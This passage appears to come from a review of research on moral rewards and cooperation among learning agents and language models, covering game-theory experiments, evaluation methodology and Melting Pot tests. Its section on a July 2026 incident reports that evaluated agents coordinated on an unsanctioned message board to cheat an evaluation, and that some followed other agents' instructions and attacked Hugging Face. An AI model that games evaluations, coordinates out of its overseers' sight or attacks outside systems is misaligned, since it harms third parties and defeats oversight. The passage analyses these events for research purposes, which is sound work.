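| Virtue-equality | 1 − (gap between the payoffs)/(sum of the payoffs) |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | Half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating |

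The utilitarian agent is a prosocial agent with a care weight of 1. The other moral rewards replace the agent's own reward instead of adding to it. The deontological and kindness rewards score the action itself, so an agent can learn from them without knowing what its co-player earned.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated with one another. Selfish agents exploited all four types in all 100 runs. The reward formulas mostly explain why. The mixed agent, for example, gets 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting.

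The deontological reward doesn't explain that agent's behaviour, because cooperating and defecting both bring a reward of 0 when the other agent has just defected. All value estimates start at 0, and under the published update rule the estimates for these two actions stay at 0, so whether the agent keeps cooperating with a defector depends on how the program breaks ties.

The equality agent protected itself by always defecting against selfish agents. Its reward is 1 when the two payoffs are equal and 0.4 when one agent exploits the other, so it does best by matching its co-player's action. But mutual defection earns the same reward as mutual cooperation, and two equality agents ended up defecting in half the runs. Equality agents also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. Tennant and colleagues found that longer training slowly led equality agents to cooperate, despite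 the equal rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

In the Stag Hunt, selfish agents defected against cooperative partners in up to 43 per cent of runs. They received a reward of 4 each round when cooperating would have given them 5, so they had failed to learn the better strategy rather than successfully exploited their partners. A partner that always cooperates may not be enough to teach a selfish agent to cooperate. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) extends the work to mixed populations, where some types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation.

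### Fine-tuning a language model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) then used the utilitarian and deontological rewards to fine-tune Gemma 2, a small open language model with about two billion parameters. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each prompt gave the payoff table and both players' previous moves, and asked which action the model would take to get the highest score. They named the actions action1 and action2 and left out the words "cooperate", "defect" and "Prisoner's Dilemma", so that the model couldn't simply repeat what it had read about the game.

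In the main experiments, the model was the only learner and its opponent played tit-for-tat. The table shows what the model learned over 1,000 training updates, with five seeds for each reward. Under every reward, any answer other than the two permitted actions brought a penalty of 6.

| Reward | Formula | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | Defected |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Almost never defected against a cooperator, and generally cooperated |
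| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Cooperated |
| Selfish and deontological combined | Own payoff, minus 3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round | Cooperated about half the time, and avoided defecting against a cooperator |

The model learned to cooperate from the moral rewards, even though the prompt always included an instruction to get the highest score.

The selfish model defected even though cooperating with tit-for-tat earns more over repeated rounds. The training software may explain this. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had to modify the same software library because the standard version treats each answer as a separate episode. A model trained that way learns to defect, because defection earns the most in any single round.

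If only the current round counts, the combined reward makes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the model's best policy. Defecting always gains the model 1, but it also brings a penalty of 3 if the opponent cooperated in the previous round. The utilitarian reward leaves the model open to exploitation, because it favours cooperating even with a defector.

Tennant and colleagues also trained two copies of the model against each other. The results were similar, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards. In another experiment, they trained models on the selfish reward for 500 updates and then on a moral reward for 500 more. These models cooperated less during training than those that had received only the moral reward, but played similarly in later tests.

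A model can also learn such preferences from examples instead of trial and error. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, on examples of the choices that a selfish or a morally motivated player would make in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn. The model doesn't have to discover cooperation by chance, but the designer has to work out the right choices in advance.

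### Transfer to other games

Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4" to check that the models weren't just repeating a familiar word.

Models trained on the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games. But the rule refers only to the opponent's last move, so a model could have passed this test while ignoring the payoff table.

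The utilitarian reward allows a harder test, because the action that produces the highest combined payoff differs between games. In Defective Coordination, each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if their actions differ. Against a random opponent, the average combined payoff is 4 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. Models trained on the utilitarian reward still cooperated almost every time. They had learned to choose the action that was best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and did not work out which action was best for both players in the new game.

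The models may have learned to prefer particular action names rather than to cooperate. When the researchers restored the original action names but swapped their meanings, selfish models appeared cooperative and morally trained ones appeared less moral, because each model kept choosing the name it had learned. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. In a version without payoffs, the models had to choose between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean alone. Their choices were closer to random, although morally trained models still leaned towards cooperation.

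*MoralReason* (2025) criticises the transfer results because the training and test games are so similar. Those experiments also lack a useful baseline, because before fine-tuning the model mostly failed to give a permitted answer, even when the prompt told it to follow a moral value. They therefore can't show whether moral rewards work better than asking a more capable model to consider the other player.

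### Rewarding mutual cooperation or the total

A language-model agent may also influence what its co-player learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired two learning copies of Gemma 2. One updated its policy after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such episodes, so its reward also reflected how its earlier actions had changed its partner's behaviour. The shaper's prompt included a running count of each outcome.

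In a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two ordinary learners both chose hare in 90 per cent of runs and averaged 1.30 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, both hunted stag and averaged 3.96. The shaper had no consideration term, but teaching its partner to hunt stag raised its own reward too.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish shaper has no such reason to aim for mutual cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its partner's reward unchanged. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs. The table shows the shaper's reward under the first scheme before the slash and under the second after it.

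| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper cooperates | 6 / 6 | 0 / 4 |
| Shaper defects | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |

A selfish partner can exploit a shaper trained on the summed reward as easily as any other prosocial agent. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that the equilibrium shifts to the shaper cooperating while its partner defects, but they give no scores for this variant.

With the bonus, the shaper prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. In this version, two ordinary learners still learned to defect and earned 1 each. With shaping, the pair cooperated, with the shaper averaging 5.88 and its partner 2.86. The two schemes give the same reward for mutual cooperation, but only the bonus makes the shaper's cooperation conditional. A designer who wants to promote cooperation with selfish learners may therefore do better to reward the joint outcome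 than to make an agent value its partner's payoff unconditionally.

### The Hugging Face incident

These experiments used a small model that answered with a single action. In July 2026, much more capable agents cooperated on a far larger scale without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities, and meant each agent to work alone. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board. Agents coordinated there for days on ways to cheat the evaluation, and a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

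Training that rewarded high scores would easily explain the cheating. But as readers of the investigation have pointed out, some agents gave up their own evaluation score to obtain information for others. This is harder to explain, because ordinary reward seeking would seem to discourage it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* offers a partial explanation. The company trains its models to communicate through a collaboration tool that lets an agent delegate work to others. OpenAI says it enables such features for only some training samples, and agents are meant to be isolated in most settings. But when it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised ways to collaborate, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when agents generalised from training with the tool, where collaboration was beneficial.

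This could explain why the agents looked for one another, but not necessarily why some made sacrifices. An agent that cares only about its own score can still benefit from collaboration, for instance by trading answers.

Some of the sacrifices may also have been smaller than they appear. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. An agent with almost no chance of solving its own task gives up very little by helping another. The informative cases are those in which an agent knew it still had a good chance of scoring.

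### Shared rewards or instructions from other agents

One hypothesis is that OpenAI trained groups of agents on a shared reward, and that the agents learned to put the group's total ahead of their own result. Suppose five agents each have a 20 per cent chance of solving their own task. One of them could abandon its task to explore an approach that would raise the other four agents' chances to 40 per cent. If each agent gets a reward of 1 for solving its own task, the agent that abandons its task reduces its expected reward from 0.2 to 0. If every agent receives the group's total, that agent's expected reward rises from 1.0 to 1.6, so training reinforces its choice to help. A care weight just above 1/4 would also be enough to reinforce this choice, since the agent gives up 0.2 and the others gain a total of 0.8.

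In the July evaluation, the agents had separate scores, so such a sacrifice would no longer have raised the score of the agent making it. But behaviour learned in training can continue after the reward changes. Baker's agents, for example, still cooperated when their objective included only their own reward, although they could also benefit from reciprocity.

The hypothesis assumes that each agent was trained with its own score and a share in the other agents' success, since an agent would need both to learn to sacrifice its score. OpenAI's explanation doesn't require this arrangement, because collaboration can be beneficial even if only the agent that delegates the work receives a score. OpenAI has used team rewards before, for agents that played the video game Dota 2 and hide-and-seek, but that shows only that the company knew the method. A shared reward also doesn't ensure that agents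 learn to help. In Malenfant and Richards' key-sharing task, most algorithms failed to teach agents to share the key, even though both agents benefited from sharing.

The agents may instead have learned to follow instructions from other agents. An agent that is given part of a job doesn't need to understand the whole job or care whether the group succeeds. If training rewards it for carrying out assignments, it may learn to treat any request from another agent as an assignment. On the message board, such an agent might give up its score because another agent told it to. OpenAI's report fits this explanation in one respect, since it lists messages between agents among the factors that led the agents away from their original goals.

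The two explanations make different predictions if an experimenter varies the request and the benefit separately:

| Situation | If the agent values the group's total | If the agent follows instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice would help others, but nobody asks for it | Gives up its score | Keeps its score |
| Another agent asks for a sacrifice that would help nobody | Keeps its score | Gives up its score |

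An agent that cares about the group has to know in each case whether a sacrifice would help. If it doesn't know, it might comply because it trusts the one asking. Accounts of the July incident suggest that some agents made sacrifices after others recruited them and told them when to act, while some volunteered and gave altruistic reasons. Compliance and altruism may both have contributed, perhaps in different agents.

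Even a clear case of volunteering wouldn't show that shared rewards caused it, because a language model could have learned about self-sacrifice from human writing. To find out, researchers could train copies of the same model with individual or shared rewards, and with or without assignments from a coordinating agent, then test all four groups on tasks with separate scores, using several seeds for each group. If shared rewards were responsible, unrequested sacrifices should be more common in the two groups trained with shared rewards. If following instructions were responsible, agents trained with assignments should comply more often with pointless requests, whichever reward they received.

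OpenAI could also check its training records to see whether agents with separate answers ever received a shared reward, and whether costly helping became more common in those runs. The outside investigation couldn't settle this, so the cause of the sacrifices remains unproven. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers work with Redwood Research, is based on six days at OpenAI and focuses on events from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research notes that the earlier incidents from training were out of scope.

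### Teammates and outsiders

Whatever caused the agents to help one another, their cooperation didn't protect Hugging Face. A shared reward counts only the agents that share it.

Suppose an agent can take an action that lowers its own reward by 1, raises the rewards of nine teammates by 0.5 each (4.5 in total), and harms an outsider by 100. A selfish agent won't take it, because it would lose 1. An agent that gives its teammates' rewards a care weight of 0.5 will, because it values the action at −1 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 1.25. Raising the care weight to 1 increases that value to 3.5. The calculation leaves out the outsider's loss, so caring more about its teammates gives the agent a stronger reason to take the harmful action.

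With a care weight of 0.5 for teammates, giving the outsider's loss any weight above 0.0125 would be enough to make the agent refrain. The problem in this example is that the reward leaves out the outsider, and a better balance between the agent and its teammates wouldn't solve it.

Earlier experiments contained milder versions of the same problem. In Baker's Oasis game, two agents learned to cooperate by keeping a third away from food. Yang and colleagues' assistants often disempowered a bystander while serving their user. Tennant and Garcia Segura used two-player games, so a high total could not come from harming a third party. Adding a third player whose losses don't count in the agents' reward would show whether training on the group's total also makes agents more willing to harm outsiders.

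The *Be Considerate* method can cover outsiders if the designer includes their value functions, but an agent working on the internet may affect people the designer didn't think to include. A penalty on certain actions, like the deontological reward, doesn't require the agent to know what each outsider would lose, though the designer still has to specify the actions. Instructions can also help. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, its models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI reports similar results for its coding product, which it describes as preliminary. These results suggest that limits on what agents may do can protect outsiders without changing the reward, at least while the agents follow them.

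## What small experiments can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on consideration terms comes from small environments in which the researchers chose the map, the rewards and the co-players. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, reached systems that were never meant to be part of their evaluation. Gridworld results can support only some claims about agents like these.

### What a small world does well

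In a gridworld, a researcher can change one thing and keep everything else the same. In the kitchen experiments, for example, the two bonuses differed only in whose value functions they used, so this difference must explain why only one of them protected the cook with an allergy. In a deployed assistant, a new reward may arrive with new training data and new users, any of which could explain a change in behaviour.

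A small environment also lets researchers compare the agents' results exactly with the best possible result. Five agents in the 2026 version of Escape Room can earn at most 17, and the best action for each combination of hunger states in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game is easy to work out. If the agents fall short, researchers can tell whether the reward favours the wrong behaviour or the agents have failed to learn the right one. In a large system, nobody knows the optimum, so these two failures are hard to tell apart.

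Finally, a single counterexample can refute a general claim. In Malenfant and Richards' key-sharing task, most of the learners never learned to pass on a key they no longer needed. This refutes the claim that agents will learn to share whenever sharing benefits all of them. Only the learners that could open their own doors count, though, because a counterexample has to meet the claim's conditions.

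A counterexample doesn't show how common the failure is, and a success in one gridworld shows only that success is possible. Claims about deployed systems usually concern how often something happens or how large an effect is, and they need much more evidence.

### An audit of the artificial guilt study

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure a care weight in people instead of choosing one by hand. They used public data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a gamble with equal chances of a high and a low payoff. Participants chose for themselves alone, chose for themselves and a partner, or had the partner choose for both. Every two to four trials, they rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

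If people feel guilt, a partner's bad result should lower their happiness more when they made the choice than when the partner did. Mehta and Shah estimated this extra drop at 1.118 and used it as the weight, w, in a game for two learning agents that took turns choosing. The agent making the choice received

reward = own payoff − w × partner's shortfall

with the result divided by 30 to keep it small. The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff fell below the gamble's average, and it is zero after a safe choice. People choosing for themselves and a partner had taken the safe option at a rate of 0.484. The last column gives the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

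| Source of the weight | w | Rate of safe choices | Gap from people | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | 0 | 0.101 | 0.383 | 0.4717 |
| Chosen by hand | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.334 | 0.3097 |
| Chosen by hand | 1 | 0.398 | 0.086 | 0.0153 |
| Human data | 1.118 | 0.459 | 0.025 | 0.0012 |

Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can set the size of a social penalty better than a designer's guess. The match is close, but it relies on an extremely uncertain estimate, with a standard error of 7.39 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −13 to 16. At the bottom of that range, the agents would gamble to make their partner lose, and at the top they would almost never gamble. The one-sided p-value is 0.44, so an estimate at least this large would occur 44 per cent of the time if people felt no extra guilt.

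The units don't match either. The regression measures happiness points per bad outcome, while w in the agents' reward is a penalty per point of the partner's shortfall, and Mehta and Shah describe no conversion. If participants had rated the same feelings from 0 to 10, the estimate would have been 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved much like the selfish ones.

The comparison between weights is also weak, because Mehta and Shah trained only one pair of agents per weight, all from the same seed. They report a standard deviation of 0.171 for the calibrated agents' rate of safe choices, but this measures variation between 1,000 test episodes of a single trained pair, not how much the rate would change if they trained another pair. Safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, so the results fit a simpler explanation, that larger penalties make agents more cautious and 1.118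 happened to be the largest weight tested. A straight line through the results for the two largest weights would reach the human rate at a weight of about 1.17.

The best choices in this game can be calculated without training an agent. Suppose a gamble pays 35 or 5, an average of 20. Half the time the partner ends up 15 short, so with a weight of w the expected penalty is 7.5w, and the agent should take any safe payoff above 20 − 7.5w. This cut-off is 12.5 for a weight of 1 and 11.6 for a weight of 1.118. Applying the same rule to all the gambles would give the correct rate of safe choices for any weight, and would show how much of the difference between 0.398 and 0.459 came from chance variation in training.

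Even a perfect match with people's choices would not show why the agents chose as they did. An agent that ignored the payoffs and took the safe option at random 48.4 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of zero. People may also choose a safe payoff because they dislike risk, even when nobody else is affected. The agents had no such dislike, so the guilt penalty may have reproduced the effect of people's ordinary caution. Measuring how often people chose the safe payoff when only they were affected would have helped to separate guilt from caution.

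Mehta and Shah acknowledge several of these limits. They describe the weight as a prior, a starting assumption about the size of the penalty, and not as a confirmed effect. Although they call the method "neurally grounded" in the paper's title, they say they used the happiness ratings and not the participants' brain scans. They also limit their claims to environments that closely resemble the human task.

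The study shows that a penalty on the partner's shortfall can make learning agents much more cautious, as the formula predicts. It also gives a good reason to compare agents with measured human choices, since ranking them by total welfare would have put the selfish agents first. It doesn't show that 1.118 is the right weight for this game or any other.

### Seeds

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that ten runs of one algorithm with the same settings, split into two sets of five, can look like the results of two different algorithms. Multi-agent experiments are especially prone to this because the agents often either learn to cooperate or fail completely. Suppose a method succeeds in half of all training runs, and a researcher compares two sets of five runs. About 11 per cent of the time, one set will have at least three more successes than the other, even though both used the same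 method and settings.

Small numbers of seeds are even less informative about rare harm. If a method causes no harm in five training runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent, because at that rate all five runs would be without harm one time in twenty. Ten harmless runs lower the limit to 26 per cent, and getting it below 5 per cent takes 59. Testing the same trained agents for thousands more episodes doesn't lower this limit, since a different seed might have produced agents that behave differently.

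In Mohamed and colleagues' Commons Harvest results, about one run in eight appears to have ended in a disastrous beam war. If that is the true rate, an experiment with three seeds would miss the problem about two times out of three.

### Tuning

Learning algorithms have many settings, such as the size of each update, and researchers usually try several before they report a result. Suppose 108 settings are all equally good, with an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 between random seeds. If a researcher tests each setting on three seeds and picks the one with the highest average, that average will typically be about 129. With new seeds, the same setting will average about 100.

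If the researcher tries only five settings for the baseline, its best average will be about 113. The new method then appears 16 points better, even though the two methods are equally good. Unequal tuning may have inflated AFP's lead over inequity aversion.

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that results on the tuning seeds often differed greatly from results on new seeds. It recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on separate ones, and warns against comparing one method's tuning results with another's test results. Testing on separate seeds avoids reporting a score inflated by tuning, but the researcher may still have picked a poor setting. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments and found that their conclusions varied more when settings were chosen using three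 seeds than when they were chosen using 100.

### Choosing the score

The choice of score can make a difference look larger or hide it. Mehta and Shah's calibrated agents were 12.8 times closer to people than the agents with a weight of 1 when measured by KL divergence, but 3.4 times closer when measured by the gap in choice rates. Both figures are correct. They differ because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap when the gap is small.

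Researchers sometimes report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This gives a stable picture of typical performance, but in a study of harm it can remove the most important evidence. With eight runs, it drops the two worst, so a single disastrous beam war would be left out of the score. Reporting the worst run alongside the average would avoid this without requiring more runs.

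Collective return can hide an unequal division of work. It makes sense to choose, before seeing the results, a score that would fall if the method caused the harm it is supposed to prevent.

### Melting Pot

Most of the agents so far were tested with co-players they had trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars to explain why agents need tests with strangers. A manufacturer doesn't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so it can't rely on them meeting the co-players they trained with.

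Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent games that tests how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Agents can train in a game for as long as their designers like. The test then places them in the same game with a background population, a set of trained agents they have never met and whose policies are fixed. In one Clean Up test, for example, the background agents clean the river only if others are cleaning. Agents do not learn during a test.

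Melting Pot calls a test resident mode when the agents under test are in the majority and visitor mode when they are in the minority. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. This exposes groups that rely on a fixed division of labour. If one agent has learned only to clean and another only to eat, a group made up of copies of either will fail.

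Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on 21 games with individual rewards and, except in zero-sum games, again with rewards shared across the group. The agents with shared rewards, which were prosocial in the same sense as Peysakhovich and Lerer's, scored lower on average with strangers than selfish agents did. In Melting Pot's version of Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well as their selfish versions in training but came closer to random play in the tests. They had met only cooperators, so they learned to cooperate but not to protect themselves from defectors.

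Clean Up was an exception. Only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random ones in that environment, because selfish agents never learned to keep the river clean. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to balance selfishness and concern for others according to the situation. Du and colleagues similarly argue that an agent must cooperate with strangers who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it.

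Each algorithm had one training run per game, so the results for a single game are uncertain. The overall pattern is more reliable because it covers many games and three algorithms.

The main score also counts only the agents under test. Suppose a visitor gives up 2 units of reward to raise the rewards of seven strangers by 1 each. The total rises by 5, but the visitor's score falls by 2. Leibo and colleagues measured the background agents' returns separately and found that they were higher on average with prosocial visitors than with selfish ones. The exceptions included cooking games that the prosocial agents had never learned to play. So the prosocial agents' low scores are evidence that strangers could exploit them, but not that they left the strangers worse off.

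### Contestants that attacked strangers

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for four games. The organisers tested the agents in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight teams scored higher than the best earlier baseline.

The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game instead of training its agents. In Territory, where agents claim parts of the map, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a stranger and tried to shoot it. Video from the contest shows two submitted agents killing the only background agent and then dividing the territory between themselves.

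The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and their definition of welfare included everyone's returns. But they ranked the teams by the returns of the submitted agents alone, and high-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off. Rewarding an agent only for its teammates' outcomes can make harming outsiders worthwhile, and this ranking had the same effect on the human designers. Trivedi and colleagues recommend using several measures of welfare in future contests.

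Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to test whether the best entries were also the most cooperative. They used labels for each scenario's demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and kept seven of the sixteen demands. For each entry, they estimated its ability to meet each demand and a base chance, the value used when a demand is absent. The predicted score is the product of the seven values, one for each demand.

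Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6. Its predicted score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70, in a scenario with none of the seven demands, and 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or 0.44, in one that requires only reciprocity. Raising the base chance to 0.99 increases these scores to 0.93 and 0.56, even though the entry is no better at reciprocity.

The higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage from scenarios that didn't reward cooperation, but they accept that a high base chance could also reflect general competence. The evidence on individual abilities is limited because some demands appeared in only a few scenarios.

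### Where tests with strangers stand in 2026

A paper can use Melting Pot's games without using its tests. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and evaluated agents only on the original games, with a single shared reward, and left out the tests with unfamiliar co-players. *RPM* (2022) included such tests, but only one for each of six games, with three seeds for its own method and four for the baselines. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested agents in a two-player mining game with three partners not used in training. Its method did best of those compared, but three is a small sample of the partners an agent might meet.

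The successor to the 2023 contest used language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes how entrants developed their agents on one set of scenarios and the organisers tested them on another.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) tests agents with unfamiliar co-players but assumes that they already know the game's map and rules. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varies the map and rules as well. In its version of Clean Up, agents have to discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are about 58 million possible sets of rules. In its version of Harvest, apples of different colours and ripeness have hidden values and growth rates. Each language-model agent plays five trials with the same map and rules and can carry notes from one trial to the next.

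None of the agents had a consideration term. In Harvest, every team of five copies of one model ate the last apple before the trial ended. The Claude Opus 5.5 team made the apples last longest. When Guo and colleagues put Claude in a team with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and its return fell to the others' level. It explained in a note that the apples it spared mostly went to others. In Clean Up, Claude kept cleaning while two of its co-players almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except five copies of Claude, but Claude earned much less than it had with its copies.

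Tests with mixed teams show that the model's restraint depends on which other agents are in the team, and that those agents can exploit its cleaning. A test with only copies of the same model would have missed both results. But Guo and colleagues tested each model on only three of the millions of possible configurations per game, so we can't tell how often these patterns would appear in the rest.

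### Concern or a narrow learned response

Testing agents with unfamiliar partners shows whether they still cooperate, but not why they avoid harm. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiment with a robot and a cat, the robot did less harm when it estimated the value of the cat's position, and also when it received a penalty for hurting the cat, so we can't tell from the number of injured cats which of the two led a robot to avoid harm.

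Suppose a robot has stopped running into the cat. It may have learned a route that happens to avoid the cat, it may be avoiding a fixed penalty for collisions, or it may be acting on an estimate of how the cat will fare. New situations would separate these explanations:

| Change in the test | Learned route | Penalty for collisions | Values the cat's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the furniture | May hit the cat | Goes around it | Goes around it |
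| The quickest way to finish involves shutting the cat away from its food | Shuts the door | Shuts the door | Leaves the door open |
| Padding makes collisions harmless | Keeps to its route | Goes around the cat | Takes the direct way |

The new map tests whether the robot has learned anything more general than a route. Shutting the door harms the cat in a way that no penalty covers, so only a robot that values the cat's position has a reason to leave it open. The padding removes the harm without changing how the situation looks, so a robot that still makes a detour is responding to the cat's presence rather than its interests. Tennant and colleagues' language models failed a similar test when they kept cooperating in a game where defecting was better for both players.

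The table assumes that the robot can predict what its actions will do in the new situation. If it bumps into the cat on a new map, it may simply be lost. The researcher should also measure how well the robot does its own task there. If it still finds its charger quickly but now hits the cat, the failure is more clearly a lack of concern for the cat.

It also matters whether the robot is retrained on the new map. Testing it without retraining shows what its policy has learned, while training a new robot with the same reward shows whether the reward works in more than one place. Alamdari and colleagues trained their learner separately in each environment and supplied the appropriate value functions for each. Their results are evidence that the reward favours considerate behaviour in several settings, but not that a learner trained in one kitchen would be considerate in another.

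### Taking the consideration term away

A researcher usually learns nothing by switching off the consideration term at test time, because a trained policy's actions depend on what the agent observes, not on the reward. Baker's agents were an exception because they could observe whose rewards counted in their objective. For most agents, the informative test is to remove the term and let them continue learning.

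In the Stag Hunt, two agents that learned to hunt stag with a prosocial reward term should continue without it, because neither gains by switching to hare alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they should start to defect, because only the term made cooperation worthwhile. Removing the term therefore helps show whether it changed what was in the agents' interest or only steered them towards an outcome that was already stable.

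If cooperation collapses once the reward term for others' outcomes is removed, the term may still have been useful, but the agents need it for as long as they learn. Continuing to train a deployed robot on task rewards alone could slowly undo its considerate behaviour. How long the behaviour lasts would be worth reporting, though slow decay can also mean that the agent has stopped exploring and hasn't yet discovered that selfish behaviour earns more reward.

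The usual baseline is agents trained without the consideration term. But adding any term also changes the size and variability of the reward, and rescaling the reward was enough to improve the results of Mohamed and colleagues' selfish agents in Commons Harvest. A stricter control would give each agent consideration values from an unrelated episode, which would have the same range but would not depend on what the agent had just done to its co-players. If these agents improved as much as those given the real term, concern for others could not explain the improvement.

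### When a demonstration of mechanism is enough

Researchers can reply that a toy experiment is meant to demonstrate a mechanism, not to predict what a deployed system will do, and that the mechanism is visible because the experiment leaves out real-world complications.

A small experiment is enough to show that something can happen, or that it doesn't always happen. For example, the kitchen experiment with the allergic cook shows that an agent can leave a room usable for itself but not for someone else. The kitchen doesn't need to be realistic, because the result depends only on the two cooks having different needs.

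Some failures in small worlds should also appear in larger ones. If a reward leaves out an outsider's losses, a more capable agent maximising it has no more incentive to protect the outsider and may find more ways to gain reward by harming it. Failures of learning may not carry over in the same way. Malenfant and Richards' agents had to discover by trial and error what a key was for, while a language model has already learned this in training. It might drop the key for others on its first attempt, so their result doesn't show that deployed agents will fail to share.

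A toy result is not enough to recommend a particular care weight or to claim that a method is safe. Craft-World's threshold of 0.011, for example, depended on a penalty the designers chose. Successes can also depend on information the designers supplied, such as the next cook's allergy.

The operator of a deployed robot would have to check that the same conditions hold before relying on such a result. If the robot preheats an oven for the next cook, the operator could record how often someone then uses it. If people used it one time in ten, most of the preheating would be wasted, however well the same reward had worked in the gridworld.
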